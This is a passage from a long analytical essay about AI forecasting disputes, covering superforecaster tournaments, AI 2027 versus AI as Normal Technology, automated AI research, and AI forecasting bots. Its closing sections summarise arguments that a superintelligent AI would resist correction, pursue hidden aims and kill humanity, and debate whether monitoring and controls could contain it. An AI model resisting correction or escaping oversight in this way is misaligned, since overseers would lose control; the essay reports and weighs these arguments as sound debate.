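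Some sceptics nevertheless wanted action now. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. These sceptics had come close to agreeing with the other side about what to do, though their probability estimates were still far apart.

### What counts as an extraordinary claim

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would soon wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that this species would go on surviving alongside something much more intelligent. One participant said the sceptics were multiplying the steps that lead to extinction, while the concerned group was multiplying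 the steps that lead to survival.

The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments more than the concerned group did. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as a difference in worldview, but one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or makes an exception for AI, which could be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to history. A third agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and an argument that doesn't persuade skilled forecasters probably isn't good enough to be an exception.

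The third reader's point is reasonable, but it assumes that the forecasters' skill extends to a question about 2100, and most of the evidence for that skill comes from political forecasts over two years or less. The study also can't show whether the difference is general, because it drew on participants' comments about one subject. The researchers suggest repeating it with a dispute unrelated to AI, which would be a better test. They also noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality played a part, but they didn't measure it.

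### Do other scientists change their minds?

FRI's participants may have behaved as experts usually do. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave complicated answers, such as that the work had shown when each side's theory held.

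The 34% is about ten people, and it probably overstates how often such projects persuade anyone. Every respondent's project had been published or was close to publication, and the survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a person could answer yes even if only the opponent had. Scholars who reported a change said both sides had moved about equally or the opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough, and nobody said the results favoured the opponent. Most still thought the work was better than their usual research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again.

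By a loose standard, FRI's participants changed their minds more often than this. Leaving out the typing error, 15 of the 22 altered their estimates. But four of the 15 were sceptics who became less worried, and at least three others were responding to the news, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. The scientists had also designed experiments together and seen new data, while FRI's participants in 2023 had mainly exchanged arguments about existing evidence.

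Even new data may not bear on the main dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, describes how researchers looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can end up compromising on something peripheral. Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the Olympiad was also peripheral to their main disagreement.

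### What the forecasts of 2022 got wrong

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities each group had given to the outcomes that occurred. MATH is a standard test of competition mathematics, MMLU of knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY of understanding of long texts.

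| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The likelihood ratios for the four results are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. These results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because language models improved faster than expected on many tasks at once. It would therefore overstate the evidence to multiply the ratios as if the results were independent, and conclude that a person who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts 65 times as much.

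The experts were also too optimistic about technology on other questions. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that continued the existing trend, but much more accurate than members of the public.

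FRI had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk, so neither camp can point to a better record. The result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-range questions, because the groups' scores differed very little and many questions concerned rare events or slow trends, on which anyone who predicted no change did well.

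More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and some separate the groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Moving without a debate

In 2025 FRI began a three-year project to survey experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, says the aim is to map what each group believes about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. Unlike the tournament, the panel isn't meant to persuade anyone, so it gives some idea of how opinions change when people mainly watch events.

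In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results and measures the change over time among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys.

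| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected level by 2040, in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Expected level by 2040, in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year for this, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |

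The gap on Silver's scale fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters changed their views. They now expect AI to arrive slightly sooner than the experts do. A survey can't show what caused the change, but AI's progress over those months is a more likely cause than argument, which had much less effect in the tournament and the collaboration.

AI was still improving faster than forecasters expected. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. In the spring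 survey, panellists expected AI to do software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before that survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

People can also make similar forecasts for different reasons. Experts and superforecasters both expected technology companies to become very valuable and build huge data centres, but some panellists thought this would be a bubble and others thought AI agents would earn the money. Their forecasts will stay similar until it is clear whether this is a bubble.

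The figures for artificial general intelligence also require careful interpretation, because panellists forecast what most of the panel would come to believe, which can differ from their own beliefs. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to how the institute had reported an earlier question framed this way, and the institute revised its report.

The panel agrees mainly about how capable and important AI will be. The sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 had already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about whether it would kill people. In the spring survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts, so the superforecasters had become more impressed by AI without becoming the more worried group. The Forecasting Research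 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's next survey, which covered danger directly, with a question about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) survey asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was 60% by 2040 and, according to Bazir, 20% by 2030. By November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, had been proved with AI.

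Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the proof alone doesn't show that the panel forecast badly. It still fits the pattern of the Olympiad and the programming test, where forecasters predicted the right kind of progress but expected it several years later than it came.

The 2023 participants had answered a similar question about the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant said 10%. If the proof meets the study's terms, which require that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of the solution, it favours the sceptics by a factor of 2. The Olympiad result favoured the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7. The two results favour different camps, so together they don't show which camp understood AI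 better.

Participants also estimated the probability of existential catastrophe with and without such a solution. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved one of the problems and 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%, respectively. These were ten-minute forecasts, so the small differences within each group may mean nothing. But if participants correctly predicted how their estimates would change, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should leave the two groups about 20 percentage points apart.

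## "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology": the search for a test between two worldviews

In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate AI research and that this will lead to superintelligence, probably within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems. After debating each other in public, the two groups looked together for an event in the next few years that one side strongly expected and the other did not, a search that Yudkowsky and Christiano had found very hard.

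### Where the limits lie

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research. By early 2026 it improves its algorithms 50% faster with these AIs than it could without them, and by January 2027 its newest model triples the pace. During that year AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task.

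The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes the sequence Kokotajlo laid out: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of the year, a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028, and general superintelligence soon after. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

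Faster research runs into limits even in *AI 2027*, which considers AIs that make research 100 times faster. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, these AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days. Their capabilities by then would depend on how much was left to discover, which is close to the crux that Hanson and Yudkowsky identified in 2008.

In the rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity until owners rearranged them around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Safety concerns also slow adoption. A tool for detecting sepsis did well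 in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They conclude that AI's economic effects would be gradual even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The two sides explain the slow development of self-driving cars differently. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, because developers could put cars on more roads and collect more data only as the cars became safer. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander wrote in reply, points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours. It concludes that current AI needs too much data and that there is no reason to expect the same of future AI.

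If Alexander is right, the limit is in the AI itself, and better AI could remove it. One of his readers, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, doubted the comparison between AI and human learners because people do many things correctly without being told how, which suggests that evolution prepared them. An AI would have to get that preparation from somewhere. Even an AI that learned as quickly as a teenager would need a regulator's permission to drive.

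### Why the first replies missed

Narayanan and Kapoor answered Alexander in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that he had mostly talked past them, which they attributed to the difficulty of understanding one worldview from inside another. A sentence written from one worldview can look foolish when read with the assumptions of the other. They also doubted that a consistent position existed halfway between the two, and said that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong.

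The two sides disagreed about what a good forecast looks like. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would be like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 and 2045, and saw the lack of a detailed answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview, because they expect human choices to determine what happens. Alexander complained that he couldn't get a timetable from them. He guessed from their comparison with the industrial revolution that they expected 50 to 100 years to pass before anything stranger happened.

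Alexander's main disagreement was about recursive self-improvement, which he expected to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed it because it was not a crux for them. They argued that an AI could not overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they added in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement, which makes it at least a partial crux.

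Some of the disagreements disappeared on closer reading. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement began. Alexander agreed, because his model had no sudden jumps either. He compared the model to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down.

They also disagreed about how AI is used now. Alexander, who is a doctor, cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which matched what he saw among his colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys measured different things, and each side cited the measure that mattered more under its own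 theory.

The two sides also interpreted national figures differently. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the hours matter more because organisations change slowly. Alexander thinks they matter less because an official could decide a country's tariffs in one session with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that each side seemed to grow more certain of its interpretation as more data came out.

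They suggested moderated conversations as a better method than written rebuttals, and had taken part in eight to ten of these conversations in the previous year. There, people can ask what a word means before building an argument on it, and they can ask stupid questions if they know that somebody will edit the conversation before publication.

### A two-day search for disagreement

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Over two days they tried to find predictions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and all of them were surprised that they couldn't find any.

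Carlini then drafted a joint article from his conversations with both sides. Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as top humans, and more quickly and cheaply.

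| Subject | What they agreed on | Where they still differed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think this may stop being true shortly before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within ten years | It would not be a normal technology | The *AI 2027* authors think it more likely than not; Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it |
| Existing tests of AI | AI may match experts on nearly all of them by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
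| Simple tasks, such as booking a flight | AI may still be unreliable at the end of 2029 | The *AI 2027* authors expect a solution within about ten years; the others expect it to take much longer |
| The world in early 2029 | It will probably look much as it did in 2025, and AI will not independently discover new science | The *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed that strong AGI would not have arrived |
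| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" agree about the near term largely because their main differences concern the 2030s and beyond. Until AI can automate its own development, both predict better test scores, unreliable products and gradual adoption. Their longer-term forecasts are far apart. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

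Some of the agreement is also very weak. The authors believed it was "possible" that AI would match experts on the existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. People who disagree strongly can accept such statements because they rule out almost nothing. Each author would have revealed more by giving a probability, as FRI's participants did.

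Both sides accepted that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology account would have failed or stopped being useful. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making its models larger. They expect an AI to need long experience of the outside world to become that capable, which would limit the pace of progress. One commenter on the article asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors had no answer yet, but said they were working together on measurements that might provide one.

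### Four models of automated AI research

Larsen and Kapoor's search was part of a larger meeting on the automation of AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and research groups. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants repeatedly talked past each other because they were picturing the process differently. The report describes four models of that process.

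In the "explosion" model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% faster. It then helps to build better AI, which takes over more of the work, and the speedup grows to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as human involvement falls towards zero. The "fizzle" model begins the same way, but improvements become so hard to find that even automated research soon slows down.

The third model comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about computers. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then

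speed-up = 1/(1 − *a*)

Automating half the work makes research at most twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it at most ten times as fast. A 1,000-fold gain, as in the explosion model, is possible only if people do no more than a thousandth of the original work. Someone who thinks AI can never choose good research questions will therefore expect a modest limit on the speedup, however quickly AI writes code.

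In the "expanding pie" model, automation keeps creating new work for people. Research may become very fast, but people remain essential because each advance requires something that AI can't yet do. The report suggests watching whether researchers inside companies keep having to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate. If they do, their role may last.

The workshop's participants mostly fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off earlier. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, because each group could explain unwelcome data as temporary. For example, AI models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected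 the models to the computer, and thought performance would improve sharply once somebody fixed it.

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about which present conditions are temporary. "AI 2027" expects current obstacles to disappear, while "AI as Normal Technology" expects new ones to appear. If no new obstacle has appeared yet, researchers can't tell whether none exists or one will appear later.

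### What the measurements of 2026 show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) included some of the data that the workshop had wanted. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

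A simplified example shows how this result could strengthen both views. Ann and Bob want to know whether AI will eventually do all AI research without people. Ann gives this a 70% chance. She thinks the tasks are a fair sample of research, so she considers the result twice as likely if full automation is coming as if it isn't, and her credence rises to 82%. Bob gives full automation a 20% chance. He thinks AI is working through the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that progress would be more uniform across tasks if AI could eventually do everything. He considers the result half as likely if full automation is coming as if it isn't, so his credence falls to 11%. The gap between their estimates has grown from 50 to 71 percentage points.

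Ann and Bob could do better by asking what happens to the 25%. Bob's explanation would lose support if AI became good at the tasks where it now fails most. Ann's would lose support if those tasks stayed hard while success on the others approached 100%. This test works only if they agree in advance on which tasks count as hard, because otherwise Bob could always point to other tasks that AI still fails.

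METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) also reported rapid progress. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

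The workshop report had suggested that highly automated AI research would require AI to complete tasks that take people several months. Three months of full-time work is roughly 500 hours, a little over four doublings away. If METR's trend continued, models would reach that level in about 15 months, in early 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a supporter of *AI 2027* can reasonably see the projection and OpenAI's target as consistent.

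A sceptic can object that succeeding half the time isn't reliable, and that tasks with checkable answers leave out much of what researchers do. The workshop report calls the remaining tasks "messy", because their instructions are vague, their success is hard to judge or they depend on other people. The objection about messy tasks has weakened, since METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but this doesn't show that models are close to handling such work alone.

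The two sides had disagreed about this kind of evidence before it arrived. In the joint article, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen treated some tests of research ability as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that high scores meant AI could do the corresponding jobs. In AI as Normal Technology they had gone further and said that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of their view, because their forecast of slow change did not depend on AI reaching a technical limit.

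This position is consistent, but it means that results from inside AI laboratories can do little to refute the main thesis of *AI as Normal Technology*. Evidence from the outside world, such as a whole industry reorganising itself around AI in two or three years, would be more relevant. *AI 2027* has a different problem. Most of the outside effects it predicts come after the automation of AI research, and by the time they were obvious, it might be too late to respond.

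Even the speed-ups in *AI 2027* wouldn't distinguish the models for some time. A commenter on the joint article imagined AI automating 60 to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027, with people still supplying the creative ideas. If those tasks made up the same share of the work, then by Amdahl's law, automating them could make research at most 2.5 to 3.3 times faster. *AI 2027* projected a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress for January 2027. Measuring that speed-up therefore wouldn't show whether it was the start of an explosion or close to the limit of partial automation.

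The workshop's participants arranged research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research strategy. They knew of no tests for the top two levels. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about those levels may appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each level to the next, which would at least show whether its progress is slowing down.

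They also suggest measuring how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task, which is relevant to the argument about self-driving cars. If AIs that were good at AI research could also learn other work from a few examples, they could quickly become useful elsewhere. If they needed large amounts of new data or repeated trials for each job, automation inside the companies would affect the outside world only after a delay.

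### Did AI discover new science early?

In the joint article, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By November 2026, more than two years earlier, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematics counts as science and the AI's contribution was independent enough, both sides were wrong. But the article defined neither "independently" nor "science", so they can still disagree about whether the forecast has failed.

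Narayanan and Kapoor have a principled reason to treat mathematics differently from fields such as medicine. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that the limits on AI progress are firmest where knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy. Mathematical proofs don't require such experiments, and a computer can often check them. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept that AI makes great discoveries in mathematics and still expect medicine to advance slowly.

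That defence protects their worldview but not the forecast, which made no exception for mathematics. The result probably favours the *AI 2027* authors slightly. They had only barely agreed that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029, so they presumably gave early discoveries a higher probability than Narayanan and Kapoor did. The article gives no probabilities for this claim, so nobody can calculate how much credit they deserve.

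Both sides would have known what they were agreeing to if the forecast had specified who chose the problem, how much help people gave and whether the discovery needed an experiment. For example, the question could have been whether, before 2029, an AI would propose a hypothesis about the physical world, design the experiment and correctly interpret the result, with people only carrying out its instructions.

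### AI against the best human forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more precise prediction, that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A machine can win at chess by calculating millions of moves, but much about an election is unpredictable, and they thought good human forecasters were already close to the best anybody could do.

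Alexander accepted that there must be a limit to forecasting ability but saw no reason for it to lie at the human level. In 1980, he wrote, somebody might have placed it at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later found superforecasters who did better, and then ways to combine their forecasts that did better still. He added that there was no reason for evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as possible.

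Narayanan and Kapoor thought the remark about evolution missed their point. They had argued that human ability depends on tools and training, and that the limit can move as polls and other data improve. Both sides therefore agree that people can become better forecasters, but they disagree about whether an AI could far outperform even a trained team with good tools.

Alexander returned to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in July 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. He called it "a great test case" and said he had thought about it longer than any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. If AI matched the best human forecasters and then levelled off, he argued, Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about persuasion and research. If it kept improving far beyond that level, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a good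 indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

In the most useful comparison, Metaculus set a team of ten professional forecasters against the top ten bots on its leaderboard on 99 questions in spring 2026. Typical tournament questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores for that season and five others. A negative score means the professionals did better.

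| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, published in December, is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The change since spring is also too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Choosing good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

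AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that edition. But the Cup has hundreds of entrants and only about 50 questions, so the winner usually needs luck as well as skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, even though its author works with a company that enters them.

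Other evidence also suggests a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, concluded in July that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Progress has roughly matched the February projection in Metaculus (2026) that AI could pass the professionals by the middle of 2027.

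Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up in 2026, but this year was never going to be a hard test of it. Their view implies that AI should catch up with trained teams and then level off, while Alexander's implies that it should keep improving. Both sides should expect a tie at the moment AI catches up, so two close results can't show whether its scores will level off or keep rising.

The prediction also needs more exact terms before it can be proven wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that making it precise would take care, and they didn't say how large a lead would be meaningful. They wrote about geopolitical events, whereas the Metaculus questions also cover companies and their products. The human forecasters' side of the comparison is changing too, because top forecasters already use AI to find information.

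If a team may use any AI it likes, a better AI improves both sides of the comparison, so the AI alone might never win by much. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept the machine's moves. A fair test of forecasting would compare an AI working alone with a trained team using the same AI, to see whether the people added anything. If they didn't, the prediction would lose its point even if the scores were equal.

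A clear win for AI at forecasting would not by itself settle the larger dispute. Alexander would take it as evidence that AI can far surpass people at research and persuasion too. Narayanan and Kapoor would lose an example supporting their view of human ability, but their argument about slow adoption could survive, because institutions can ignore even excellent forecasts.

Alexander gave an example of this himself. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which his allies were working hard to achieve. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably too unusual for them to judge well, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his worldview.

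### Acting together without believing the same things

The two sides found it much easier to agree on what governments and companies should do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this more important than agreement in belief. In the joint article, all the authors supported these positions:

- Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
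- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine their systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers and safety researchers.
- Governments should employ people who can follow developments in AI.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for signs of one.

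The two groups often support openness for different reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion because they expect rapid self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it, but think the public needs to know about companies' AI systems and safety incidents. Greater openness would also provide better evidence about which side is right.

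Such agreement is easiest when a measure has only small drawbacks. Suppose a measure would prevent 200 units of harm if superintelligence is near and do nothing otherwise. Its expected benefit is 100 units for a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is near, and 2 units for a person who thinks the chance is 1%. Both should support the measure if its drawbacks amount to one unit of harm, but only the more worried person should if they amount to 20. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probabilities and instead favour measures that would make society more resilient even if AI remains a normal technology.

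Alexander described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents. They disagree over measures that would guard against superintelligence but do harm in a more ordinary future. Narayanan and Kapoor reject limits on who may have advanced AI, because they think these would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile. Alexander doubts that governments could respond to an emergency more easily if AI had spread beyond anyone's control. He also wants any trade-off to give proper weight to the chance that AI will be the greatest challenge people have ever faced.

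The two groups also disagree about what would keep an advanced AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring, restricted access and similar controls can work without perfect alignment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems but expect these controls to fail against strong AGI. A company can satisfy both groups by working on controls and alignment together. It can no longer do so if only the controls are ready when it has to decide whether a new system is safe enough to use.

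Support for a general principle can also hide disagreement about the details. Most people at the CSET workshop wanted companies to reveal more about automated research, but they disagreed about whether the law should require it. Some participants with government experience said companies already shared information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict requirement could give company lawyers more say over what to release and reduce what officials learn as a result.

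In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to base strategy on even broader goals. They argue that to benefit from AI, people need a way of living with it that leaves them meaningful control over their future, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese translation of the paper for Fudan University, stresses that the United States and China both want to keep the ability to determine their own futures.

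Nearly everyone in this dispute could accept those goals, which makes them a useful place to start negotiations. But the goals don't determine what to do about a particular AI system. If a company planned to automate its research, Kokotajlo might see a direct threat to human control, while Kapoor might see another software tool that people can supervise. Both could support disclosing the plan and still disagree about whether to let it go ahead.

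## The dispute over whether "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" can be tested

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put dates on their forecast, so readers can compare it with events, but Yudkowsky and Soares put none on theirs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that every human will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", a claim the blogger segyges quotes in full before attacking it. Yudkowsky is just as confident in conversation. When he first met a reporter from The New York Times, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%.

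The argument starts from how developers make AI. They adjust a model's internal numbers over and over until its behaviour scores well, a procedure called gradient descent, rather than writing down its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected animals for leaving descendants and produced peacocks' tails and people who like ice cream. Either result would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and almost certainly different from ours. Because resources help with nearly any aim, they argue, a much more capable AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own.

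Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method works only while an AI is too weak to resist correction. Once an AI is powerful enough that it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, they argue, whatever keeps it friendly must work the first time.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also claims that the outcome is much easier to predict than the path to it. One of the book's three parts illustrates a possible path with a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The claim resembles a beginner's situation against a chess champion, where she can't predict the champion's moves but knows she will lose. However, she knows this because champions have beaten thousands of beginners. Nobody has a record of games against superintelligences, so confidence in the book's prediction has to come from its argument.

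### The charge that no observation could count against it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the book's theory makes no testable predictions. The three run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They ask only that a theory about how training shapes AI predict something about today's AIs, and don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. If the theory predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives, nobody can find out that it is wrong early enough for that to matter.

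Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book's online appendix that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, we should suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of poisoning them. They argue that many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody should take the sinister ones seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

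They also complain about the theory's history. Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing about alignment long before language models existed. They didn't predict those models, or that developers would find it fairly easy to make models that capable act friendly. Yet each time the evidence seemed to go against them, they said their theory had always allowed for it.

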